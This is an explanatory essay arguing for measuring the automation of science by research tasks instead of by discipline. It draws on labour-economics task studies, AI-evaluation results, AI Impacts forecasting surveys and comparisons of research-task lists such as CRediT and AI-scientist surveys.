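# Research Tasks Instead of Disciplines as the Unit for Measuring the Automation of Science

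## The problem with one date for automating science, and the proposal to count tasks

The automation of science is the transfer of research work from people to machines. Instruments and computers have long been taking over parts of that work. Telescopes outperform the eye, and statistical software does calculations that nobody would attempt by hand. AI systems now also search and summarise the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code, and draft papers. Forecasters therefore often ask when AI will automate science, as though it would all happen on one date.

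An alternative is to break research into tasks, such as designing an experiment or analysing data, and track AI's progress on each. Labour economists already study ordinary jobs this way. Whether the method works for research depends on how much the sciences have in common.

### A proof and a grassland

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified every step. The work required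 no laboratory, samples or growing season. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science "can rest on reasoning alone".

Ecology often cannot move at that speed. *Ecology Looks Contradictory Until You Ask What Plants Are Short Of* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a twelve-year experiment at Cedar Creek, a research reserve in Minnesota. Jane Catford and two colleagues at King's College London published the results in 2026. Researchers sowed grassland species into old farm fields at three stages of recovery, from bare ground to about 80 years after farming stopped. Slow-growing species took at least six years to reach their greatest cover. In the middle-aged field, the harm that repeated mowing and tilling did to those species became clear only after year five. Sowing more seed helped at first, but most of that advantage had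 gone by year twelve. Most ecological experiments run for less than three years, so a typical study would have stopped before the slow species peaked. An AI system might have improved the design or learned more from the records, but it could not have produced the year-twelve data any earlier.

People still tend to treat success in one field as a sign of progress in all of them. Three days after the announcement, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the proof was the beginning of advanced superintelligence. It may have been, but the proof is little help in predicting how soon anyone could finish a second Cedar Creek.

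Suppose that each field has a date at which AI becomes able to carry out its research without people. A single date for science summarizes these field dates, and it is informative only if they lie close together. The heterogeneity problem is the objection that they do not, because fields differ so much in what their research requires that no one milestone describes the automation of all science. A forecaster who chose the earliest field date would count number theory and ignore ecology. One who chose the latest would count no progress until the slowest field had caught up. An average would depend on how much weight each field gets, and there is no agreed way to weight number theory against ecology.

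Giving each field its own date is only a limited improvement, because the same spread appears within fields. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, predicts that automation of the wet lab, where people handle physical samples and chemicals, will arrive task by task, beginning with assays (laboratory tests) that laboratories run at large scale. Most laboratory tasks belong to a long tail of less common procedures, which Carroll expects machines to take over only around the time they can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing. If this forecast is even roughly right, "automated biology" is nearly as unclear a milestone as "automated science".

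### Research as a bundle of tasks

The proposal is to measure the automation of science by research task instead of by discipline. A research task is a step of research that someone can describe and assess separately. A common coarse list has six tasks: literature synthesis, hypothesis generation, experiment design, execution, analysis and writing. Other lists divide the work differently, and some have more than sixty entries. The Cedar Creek experiment illustrates each of the six tasks.

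Literature synthesis means finding earlier work and organising it into a coherent account of what is known. For Cedar Creek, that account includes conflicting results, since disturbing the ground helped sown species to establish in German grasslands but not in California. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) defines hypothesis generation in biomedicine as identifying a promising problem, formulating a testable hypothesis and judging whether a test is feasible. For Cedar Creek, one hypothesis is that the scarcest resource limits growth, so disturbance helps only where it relieves the shortage. Experiment design turns the hypothesis into a plan that specifies which fields to use, how much seed to sow, and which half of the plots to mow and till every three years.

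Execution means carrying out the plan, which here meant sowing, mowing and waiting twelve years. Analysis uses cleaning, statistics and checking to turn six rounds of plant records into estimates of what each factor did. Writing organises all this into a paper that other ecologists can read and criticise.

The model for such a list comes from the economics of work. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines usually take over a task after people have done it long enough to codify it, and the occupation may survive with a different set of tasks. Whether a machine takes over a task depends on cost as well as capability. Nissan used many robots to build cars in Japan and far fewer in India, where labour was cheaper,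 although the same robots were available in both countries.

Autor also points out that occupational labels hide tasks that different jobs share, which is why the approach appeals to anyone comparing sciences. Office clerks and assembly-line machine operators are far apart in the official classifications, yet both do much routine work that machines can take over. Disciplinary labels may hide similar overlaps. For example, economists and cell biologists both clean data. Changing the unit can also alter the conclusions, and forecasts of job automation changed substantially when economists began to count tasks instead of whole jobs.

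### O\*NET

Most of this economic research relies on the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used the database in some way. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, it has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with full data. Its hierarchy has 41 general work activities at the top, followed by 325 intermediate activities, over 2,000 detailed activities and more than 19,000 task statements.

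One feature of O\*NET that matters for research tasks is its hierarchy. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes in a review of automation forecasts that a task statement often belongs to a single occupation, whereas the broader work activities recur across many. Making occupations comparable therefore means losing detail. The entry for computer and information research scientists, for example, begins with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that this could describe almost anything an AI engineer does, and proposes a much finer list for AI research alone.

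The other feature is the task ratings. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) describes an August update that drew on job holders and occupational experts and included ratings of tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. An economist can use such ratings as weights to combine task scores into a score for an occupation. The list of six research tasks has no such ratings.

### Automation, assistance and deskilling

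The Epoch AI review distinguishes three meanings of "AI can do this task." In full automation, the technology performs the task. In partial automation, or assistance, a person still performs it but becomes more productive. In deskilling, the task requires less skill, so someone with less training can do it.

Autor's airport example has two of these in one job. Check-in machines automate issuing boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers assist the remaining gate agents by helping them find alternative flights quickly. Autor cites nurse practitioners, who increasingly diagnose and prescribe in place of physicians, as an example of work opening to people with different training. In a grassland study, all three could happen to plant identification. A system might name every species from photographs without human review, suggest names that a botanist confirms in half the usual time,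 or let a volunteer do what only a botanist could do before.

Automation removes the need for a person's time, while assistance only reduces it. Deskilling may leave the hours unchanged but allow many more people to do the work. Epoch AI found that much of the literature measuring the automatability of work does not carefully distinguish the three. News reports can blur them too. Williams wrote that a mathematician working with Claude had discovered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while Euronews credited Claude with solving it. Anyone tallying automated research tasks would have to decide which description to follow.

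### What the proposal offers

Counting tasks is a good proposal because, at a high level, fields share steps. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lists defining a question, developing an approach, collecting and analysing data, and writing up results as steps "familiar to science". If AI becomes good at one of them, many fields might improve at once, but a count by discipline would show only small, separate changes.

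Tasks are also easier to test than disciplines, because a test can give an AI system fixed inputs for a single task, and nobody could do the same for all of ecology. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) assesses AI systems separately on generating ideas, designing experiments and synthesising papers. The system receives a ready-made research idea for the design test, and the idea, experiment plan and findings for the paper test. This way, a poor idea cannot lower the score for design.

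A task count can also change every year, whereas a milestone for a whole field shows no progress until the field reaches it. Epoch AI suggests tracking the fraction of tasks that AI has automated, and points out that a task list also shows which parts of a job a rising benchmark score does and doesn't cover. Some general surveys already describe AI's role partly in terms of tasks. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats help with literature synthesis, experiment design and data analysis as one of the three main roles of AI in science.

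### Sameness, completeness and adding up

None of this yet solves the heterogeneity problem. The proposal would solve it if one set of task results described every field well enough that nobody had to ask which field a project belonged to. If the differences between fields reappeared in the task count, the proposal would only move the problem. It may still be more tractable there, since an ecologist can measure how many weeks a field season takes but can't measure in advance when AI will have automated ecology. However, the proposal would no longer offer a single measure for all of science. Three questions that apply to any attempt to measure research by tasks can distinguish the two outcomes.

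The same task can involve different work in different fields. Execution, for example, can mean working with cells in a lab or running a script. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* divides biomedical research into nine tasks and classes only execution as physical, which involves managing materials and maintaining equipment. In *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, the corresponding stage consists of writing code, running it and interpreting the results. For social science, *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) rates execution as the most automatable type of task, because people can codify the work and verify the output. Jones notes more generally that specific steps "vary substantially" with the field and the research question, from standard regression methods in economics to phosphoproteomics (the large-scale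 study of a chemical modification of proteins) in cancer biology.

A task would be the same across fields if a result for it in one field predicted the results in others. If every field needs its own score for execution, then counting tasks only replaces the single date for science with a table of fields by tasks, in which scores for the same task still vary between fields.

The list may also leave out some of the work. Jones describes an economics project on US administrative data in which the researchers must win approval from the Census Bureau, gain access to a secure data centre and, at the end, complete a disclosure process. None of these steps fits easily under the six headings. The list also has no entry for checking somebody else's result, as the independent mathematicians did with Alpöge's proof. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) also divides research into six stages, but has no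 separate stage for analysis. Tasks can also become unnecessary. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of communicating with each other. It also concedes that AI might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all.

Any list of research tasks will leave some work out. This would do no harm if the unlisted work took a small and similar share of the time in every field. But it might take almost no time in number theory and a third of the time in a field that depends on permits, land or patients. The two fields could then have identical task scores even though AI does much more of the research in one than in the other, because the scores don't count the unlisted work.

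Even with uniform tasks and a complete list, someone has to combine the results. In a hypothetical example, two projects each take 100 weeks, with execution taking 10 weeks in one and 90 in the other. AI cuts the time for the other five tasks to almost nothing in both projects but doesn't change execution. The task results are identical, but the first project now takes about 10 weeks, making it roughly ten times as fast, while the second takes about 90, making it only 1.1 times as fast. The difference comes entirely from the task weights, which are the shares of a project's time that each task takes.

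Weighting tasks by their share of time is only the simplest option. Jones notes that the right way to average task results depends on the desired outcome. In an exam, a wrong answer loses one mark, so a plain average is reasonable. In rocket design, one failed component can destroy the whole rocket, and good scores elsewhere do not make up for it. Economists have formal models of how a whole depends on its weakest parts. Autor also warns that some bundles of tasks are hard to split. A support technician who only reads aloud from a screen gives worse service than one who understands the software, even if a person or machine has performed every task. A researcher who receives an analysis without having seen the experiment may be in a similar position.

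Adding up automated tasks would work if one set of weights and one rule for combining them gave roughly the right answer in every field. If ecology and number theory need different weights, then what a statement such as "AI has automated four of the six research tasks" implies about the speed of science depends on the field.

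## Jobs or tasks: how changing the unit changed earlier forecasts of automation

Labour economists had to choose between jobs and tasks as the unit for measuring automation long before anyone faced that choice for science. When they switched from jobs to tasks, one estimate of the share of US jobs at high risk of automation fell from 47% to 9%, although nobody had reassessed what machines could do.

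### Routine tasks

Economists who studied how technology changes the demand for skill used to describe an occupation by the average education of its workers, as Autor and Price (2013) recall in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*. That measure can show that an occupation employs more graduates than before, but not what those graduates do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, looked at the tasks workers perform. They argued that computers replace workers in mental or manual tasks that follow explicit rules, such as adding up accounts or repetitive assembly, but make workers more productive in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication.

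If this is right, cheaper computers should shift human work away from rule-based tasks, and employers should want more people who are good at other tasks. In the published version of *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the model explains 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from tasks changing within occupations that kept the same name, which an economist would miss by counting only how many people held each job.

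### From 47% to 9%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, returned to the occupation as the unit and estimated a probability of computerisation for each of 702 US occupations. They thought that machine learning and mobile robots were enabling machines to do non-routine tasks such as driving and legal writing. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) describes how Frey and Osborne arrived at their figures.

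Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET's descriptions of 903 occupations and merged these into 702, averaging the task information for those they combined. At a workshop in Oxford, machine-learning researchers read the descriptions and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do each job, given enough data. Frey and Osborne kept the judgements on the 70 occupations about which the experts were most confident. They trained a statistical model to predict those yes-or-no judgements from nine attributes they expected to hold machines back, such as manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness. The model then estimated the probability that each of the other 632 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high-risk, and these employed 47% of US workers. The forecast covered an unspecified period, "maybe a decade or two".

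This calculation used tasks only as an average for each occupation. Every bookkeeping clerk in the country therefore had the same 98% probability of automation, and all of them counted toward the 47%. Other researchers applied the same scores to other countries and obtained 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany, assuming that jobs with the same title are equally automatable everywhere.

Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different tasks, so they used the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), a survey in which individual workers report what they do at work. They first matched each American worker in the survey to Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several occupations and received a candidate score from each.

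Arntz and colleagues next estimated how the scores varied with the characteristics of each job. Scores were higher where people spent more of their time selling, exchanging information or using their hands, and lower where they cooperated with colleagues or tried to influence others. They used this relationship to predict a score for each worker, gave more weight to the candidate scores closest to the prediction, and estimated the relationship again. They repeated these steps until the weights settled, which gave each worker an individual score. Only 9% of American workers scored 70% or more. Across 21 countries, the share also averaged 9% and ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

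Bookkeeping clerks illustrate why the figure fell. In a separate US survey with more detailed job codes, only 24% of them did no group work and had no face-to-face contact in their jobs. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 92%, the share was 4%. Most people in these "high-risk" occupations therefore spent some of their time on tasks that were hard to automate.

The 70% threshold for high risk magnified the effect. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a score of 75%, so all 100 count as high-risk. If the workers are then scored individually, and 60 get 65% while 40 get 90%, the average is still 75% but only 40 count as high-risk. In an occupation just below the threshold, the same spread would put some workers above it. But Frey and Osborne's scores clustered near the two extremes, with a large group at the top. The individual scores were less extreme at both ends,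 and few stayed above 70%.

The 9% estimate also reflects more than tasks. A regression's predictions usually vary less than the scores used to fit it, so some bunching towards the middle would have appeared even if the reported tasks were only weakly related to automation. The model also includes education, income and gender. Above all, Arntz and colleagues took their information about what machines can do from Frey and Osborne's scores, and so ultimately from the judgements at the Oxford workshop. The 38-point difference between the two estimates therefore comes from the unit and the statistics that go with it, not from new evidence about technology.

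Their comparison of countries better supports examining the tasks within jobs. Differences in the mix of occupations explained little of the gap between most countries and the United States. The larger differences were within occupations, where people with the same job title did more automatable work in some countries than in others.

### Testing AI on the tasks

Neither of these forecasts tested a machine on actual work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) later did so in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech. They gave AI models tasks from different occupations and asked workers in those occupations to judge the results. The first results, in March 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. By July the researchers had 60,845 evaluations of 6,648 tasks.

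The study began with 18,786 task statements from O\*NET and used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to select tasks where such a model might save at least 10% of the time. About 63% qualified. A later model, GPT-5, turned each selected task into short examples of real work that contained all the necessary information and required only a written answer. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer, unedited, as minimally sufficient.

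Sixty percent of answers met that standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and just over a quarter were of superior quality. These rates combine results from weak and strong models, and even the newest model is more than a year old, so current systems would probably do better.

Mertens and colleagues also wanted to know whether automation arrives gradually or abruptly. They modelled the probability of success as a function of the time *T* that a person needs for the task:

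P(success) = Λ(α + β log₁₀ *T*)

Here Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β is its slope. If the slope is steep, models almost always succeed on short tasks and almost always fail on long ones, with a narrow band of lengths in between. A better model moves that band towards longer tasks, and people who do the tasks it passes over see AI go quickly from useless to competent. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the slope is flat, each improvement raises success rates somewhat for tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide.

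Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, in which success fell only gradually as tasks got longer. They estimated the slope, β, at −0.27, which means that if models succeed on 60% of tasks of a given length, they succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. They compared this with work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, on 170 tasks in research and software engineering. The METR data gave a slope of −1.08, at which success would fall from 60% to about 34%. In the MIT data, newer models improved on older ones by a similar amount on short and long tasks. If the trend continued, frontier models would produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat that as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

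Mertens and colleagues suspect that their curve is flatter than METR's because the kinds of task differ. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a bug, whereas many of theirs are open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge. Very short tasks do not explain the difference, since dropping them from the METR data left the slope at −0.99, and errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain it. Inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues doubt that this had much effect. Either way, a forecaster could conclude that automation will be sudden or gradual depending on which tasks were in the sample and how people scored them.

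Success also varied by type of job. In life, physical and social science, 54.8% of answers were good enough, close to the 55.6% for computing and mathematics. Legal work had the lowest rate, at 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69%. Because the researchers had removed physical work, the repair figure covers only the parts of the job that someone can do in writing. It is therefore no guide to when a machine will be able to mend a boiler. The science figure has the same limitation, since tasks like sowing and mowing the plots at Cedar Creek would also have been removed. It also averages chemists, ecologists and economists together.

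The effect of task length on AI's success differed between job families. The slope was −0.39 in personal care, −0.24 in science and close to zero in several others. Mertens and colleagues offer a possible explanation that treats a task as a chain of steps in which a single fatal error ruins the result. Success would then fall faster with length where longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on one another. Two tasks that each take a person a day may therefore differ in how hard they are for AI.

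The 60% success rate counts every rated answer once, whether the task takes half an hour or a week, so it doesn't measure the share of working time that AI could take over. The median task took 2.75 hours but the mean was 10.6, so a minority of long tasks accounts for most of the hours. To turn the success rate into an estimate for a whole job, someone would have to weight tasks by time and frequency and account for the physical work that the researchers left out.

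### Every task, or every occupation

Economists who switch from jobs to tasks know that they have changed the calculation, but a long-running survey of AI researchers suggests that wording alone can have a large effect on forecasts. AI Impacts, a research organisation, runs the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues answered.

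One randomly chosen group forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider whether automation would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The results for all three published rounds were far apart.

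| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap was already present in the first round of the survey, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a forecast of 122 years until full automation of labour. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found the gap in the raw answers from 2023 too, so it is not a side effect of averaging. Respondents asked when the chance of automation would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Those asked for the probability of automation within 20 years gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

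These answers are hard to reconcile because an occupation is made of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. If an occupation counts as one large task, as the survey's designers intended, the date for every task should be the same as the date for every occupation or slightly later, but it was 69 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those forecasting occupations may have allowed for a catastrophe. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and thought about when employers would replace people. Or they may have included physical work when thinking of occupations but not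 of tasks.

A former AI Impacts employee finds none of these explanations fully satisfying in *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. Probably few respondents read the questions closely enough for the line about disruption to matter so much. The employee's best guess is that people differ in what they imagine a task is. A "task" may sound narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes vague responsibilities that nobody would write down as a task.

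The examples in the survey may have reinforced that impression. Before giving a date for the automation of all tasks, respondents considered four from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. Respondents asked about all occupations first considered truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. On average, respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks, so people who had just thought about those jobs may have had harder work in mind. One could check this in the existing data by seeing whether people who happened to receive easier tasks also gave earlier dates for all tasks.

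The forecast for one of the 39 tasks also suggests that people were not picturing the whole range of work. The combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2050, three years after the date for every task, although mostly different people answered the two questions. Williams reported a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, 24 years ahead of the forecast. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, so it may not satisfy the survey's condition that the machine receive no further human input.

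In a 2018 survey at three AI conferences, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) asked what share of paid human tasks AI could automate, rather than asking about every task. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Respondents thus expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. If they were right, the date for "every task" depends mainly on a small remainder of tasks that a survey respondent may easily forget.

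Adamczewski found that others had reported the task date, which is earlier, far more widely than the occupation date. He proposes combining the two, which gives 2073. This makes it harder to quote only the more exciting number, but it doesn't explain why the two dates differ.

These dates may already have moved. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a fourth round, held in 2024, were coming soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a different panel raised its expectations of AI's impact during the nine months to spring 2026. A general shift towards earlier dates would not close the gap between tasks and occupations, which widened between 2016 and 2022.

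### The same choice in research

In the 2023 survey, forecasts for research also differed between individual tasks and the whole job. Respondents collectively gave AI a 50% chance of being able to replicate a machine-learning study within 12 years, and of being able to carry out a new one and write a paper fit for a leading conference within 19. But they expected the occupation of AI researcher to become automatable later than any listed task, more than 27 years away. The extra years may reflect work that the tasks leave out, such as deciding which questions deserve a research programme, or they may be another effect of the wording.

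The precedent from labour economics is a good reason to examine what researchers within each field do. "Ecologist" covers both people who sow plots and people who only model other people's records, so a single score for ecology would describe neither group well. Researchers could report their tasks, as the workers in PIAAC did, and an analyst could then see how much the work varies within a field before comparing that field with another.

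Changing the unit would not by itself make a forecast more accurate. If experts scored whole fields and someone counted those above 70%, later switching to tasks could make the total several times smaller without any change in AI. Publishing the full distribution of scores would at least show how many fell just above or below 70%.

Wording could matter as much. People may give an earlier date for AI doing all six research tasks than for AI doing ecology, because they associate "execution" with running a script and "ecology" with twelve years of fieldwork. Asking the same people both questions would show the size of the gap. The questions would also need to specify whether physical work counts, and whether the AI or a person decides what to study.

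## Lists of research tasks compared: what they include, omit and assume

Some lists of research tasks include physical work or the decision about what to study, and others don't, depending on who drew them up and why. Psychologists wanted to explain how people make discoveries, publishers wanted to credit co-authors fairly, and AI researchers wanted to sort a growing number of tools. Their lists have between three and fourteen entries and differ even on whether data analysis is a separate task.

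### Discovery as problem solving

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon (1987) argued that discovery needs no special theory, because scientists use the same mental processes as chess players choosing a move or doctors making a diagnosis. Mostly they do heuristic search, which means exploring possibilities with rules of thumb. He named eight kinds of task that scientists set themselves: formulating problems, discovering interesting phenomena, finding laws in data, inventing ways to represent phenomena, deriving and testing the consequences of theories, designing experiments, finding mechanisms that explain a regularity, and inventing instruments. He added that there were undoubtedly others.

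Simon, Pat Langley and two colleagues supported this view with computer programs that started with roughly the knowledge past scientists had and made the same discoveries. The programs in their 1987 book dealt mainly with one of the eight tasks, finding laws in data. A later program, KEKADA, simulated the strategy Hans Krebs used to discover the chemical pathway by which the body makes urea. When a result differed from its prediction, KEKADA searched for an explanation.

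If Simon is right, a research task requires the same thinking in every field. But his law-finding programs also needed data that a smooth formula could fit, and such data were much easier to find in the physical sciences than in biology or social science. Simon had come across them only once in his own career, in figures on word frequencies and city sizes. A program could therefore be equally good at finding laws in every field and still have little suitable data in some of them.

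A simpler model came from the psychologists Kevin Dunbar and David Klahr, who described discovery as a search through two "spaces", one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. Its three main components are finding a hypothesis, testing it and evaluating the evidence. In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes* (1988), they based the model on studies in which people learned to program a toy robot tank and then had to work out what an unexplained key did. Adults succeeded 95% of the time. Only two of 22 children aged 8 to 11 found the rule, although 14 were certain they had.

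Poor experiments were only part of the children's difficulty. Both groups ran 17% of their programs in a region of the experiment space that could give highly informative results, but only the adults could work out the rule from them. The number typed after the key selected which steps the tank would repeat, but 20 of the children assumed throughout that it set the number of repetitions. A score for experiment design alone would have missed much of the difference between the groups.

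People in the studies also used experiments to find hypotheses. Adults who could not think of the right rule in advance discovered it only by generalising from what the tank did. Experimenting can therefore be part of hypothesis generation, which is a problem for any list that puts the two in a fixed order.

Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, gave a harder puzzle to more than 100 people and concluded that two spaces were too few. Their participants also searched for new ways to describe the data and for new kinds of experiment, so the model adds a space for each. In this model, fields share the general rules of thumb, such as analogy, that people use to invent new kinds of experiment, but the resulting methods are usually unique to one field.

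### Contributor roles and AI surveys

Publishers had a practical reason to divide up research, since a list of authors does not show who did what. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, dates from 2014 and became a US national standard in 2022. *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, the official page of NISO, the standards body that maintains it, presents 14 roles as the key types of contribution to research outputs: conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing it, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. When the standard came out, Library Learning Space (2022) reported that more than 50 organisations, most of them publishers, already used CRediT.

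CRediT works across disciplines because its roles are general. A particle physicist and a historian can both claim "investigation", which is enough to give them credit, but readers learn almost nothing from it about what either did. Journals can also record whether a contribution was lead, equal or supporting, according to IOP Publishing's *CRediT*, a technical guide. These levels can't serve as task weights, because someone can lead on a role that took an afternoon. CRediT also has no role for reviewing the literature, although NISO (2022) calls the system "simple but comprehensive".

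AI researchers drew up their lists to classify software. *A Survey of AI Scientists* lists six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and paper generation. Paper generation combines ideas, experiments, writing and review into a finished manuscript, so it overlaps with all the earlier stages. *AI4Research* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists five tasks: understanding individual papers, surveying the literature, discovery, writing and peer review. "Discovery" includes proving theorems and conducting experiments, so work on the Riemann hypothesis and twelve years of fieldwork at Cedar Creek would count as the same task.

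Two surveys from 2026 divide the work differently again. *AI for Auto-Research* has eight stages: idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, tables and figures, paper writing, peer review, rebuttal and revision, and dissemination through formats such as posters and videos. *AutoResearch AI* has five: background literature, hypotheses and planning, experiments, validation, and reporting. It also describes five levels of autonomy, from research by people alone to research that needs no routine human involvement.

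| List and origin | Purpose | Tasks | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, cognitive science, 1987 | Explain discovery as problem solving | 8 | Literature, writing, funding, ethics approval, training, peer review |
| Dunbar and Klahr, psychology, 1988 | Explain how adults and children reason | 3 | Choosing the question, literature, instruments, writing, funding |
| CRediT, publishing, 2014 | Record who contributed what | 14 | Literature, ethics approval, outside peer review |
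| Chen and colleagues, AI, 2025 | Classify AI tools for research | 5 | Funding, ethics approval, building instruments, training |
| *A Survey of AI Scientists*, AI, 2025 | Compare systems that automate research | 6 | Separate analysis stage, funding, ethics approval, building instruments, training |
| *AI for Auto-Research*, AI, 2026 | Follow AI through the life of a paper | 8 | Physical experiments, funding, ethics approval, training |
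| *AutoResearch AI*, AI, 2026 | Compare how much control AI has | 5 | Funding, ethics approval, building instruments, training |

These divisions would affect any simple count of automated stages. Suppose an AI system can't produce results, but can take finished ones and make the figures, write the paper, review it, answer other reviewers and prepare a poster. It would have automated five of the eight stages in *AI for Auto-Research*, but at most two of the six in *A Survey of AI Scientists*. The eight-stage list puts all coding and experiments into one stage and spreads the handling of results over five. That suits a guide to software, but giving each stage equal weight would be a strange way to measure research.

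Several of the lists also assume that work flows in one direction. Chen and colleagues write the whole process as a chain of functions, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input:

result = review(write(discover(survey(comprehend(question)))))

A chain like this suits tests of single tasks with fixed inputs, but it leaves out repeated work because it has no way back to earlier tasks. The people with the robot tank went back and forth between hypotheses and experiments, and *AI for Auto-Research* acknowledges that a reviewer's criticism can send researchers back to run more experiments.

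### What short lists leave out

Of the tasks these lists omit, choosing a problem is the one whose importance is hardest to judge by the time it takes. In 1935 Simon, then a student, looked at how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. According to economic theory, officials should spend until another dollar brought the same return on either. Nobody seemed to be doing this, and he could not see how anyone could. He began to wonder how people decide when they cannot calculate the best choice, and he wrote in 1987 that he had never needed to find another problem. If tasks were weighted by hours, choosing this problem would count for almost nothing in his career, although all his later work followed from it. The AI surveys include idea generation, but an evaluator can score many ideas without learning which one is worth decades of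 work.

Of the seven lists, only CRediT includes funding, and none includes ethics approval as a task. The "ethical compliance" step in *A Survey of AI Scientists* concerns disclosing AI's part in writing a paper. Omitting ethics approval distorts comparisons between fields, because a medical researcher may be unable to start without an ethics committee's permission, which a number theorist doesn't need.

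Simon's list includes building instruments, and CRediT's "resources" role can cover supplying them, but the AI surveys mostly assume the equipment is available. Training is also mostly left out, with CRediT's "supervision" role coming closest to it. A single project can often skip training by hiring people who already know the methods, but a field that still needs people must eventually train new ones.

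Most of the AI lists include peer review, but none of the older ones do. CRediT reasonably leaves it out because outside reviewers do not contribute to the paper in the sense that earns credit. A measure of how fast science moves would still have to include the time reviewers take.

### DARPA's separate projects

A task list can also serve as a plan for automation. *Remaking the landscape of scientific expertise*, a sociological study presented in August 2026, examines projects funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and by others. It draws on interviews with 26 people, including DARPA contractors and programme managers. The study found that each project split scientific work into separate tasks that a machine might do, and that the projects rarely tried to build a complete robot scientist.

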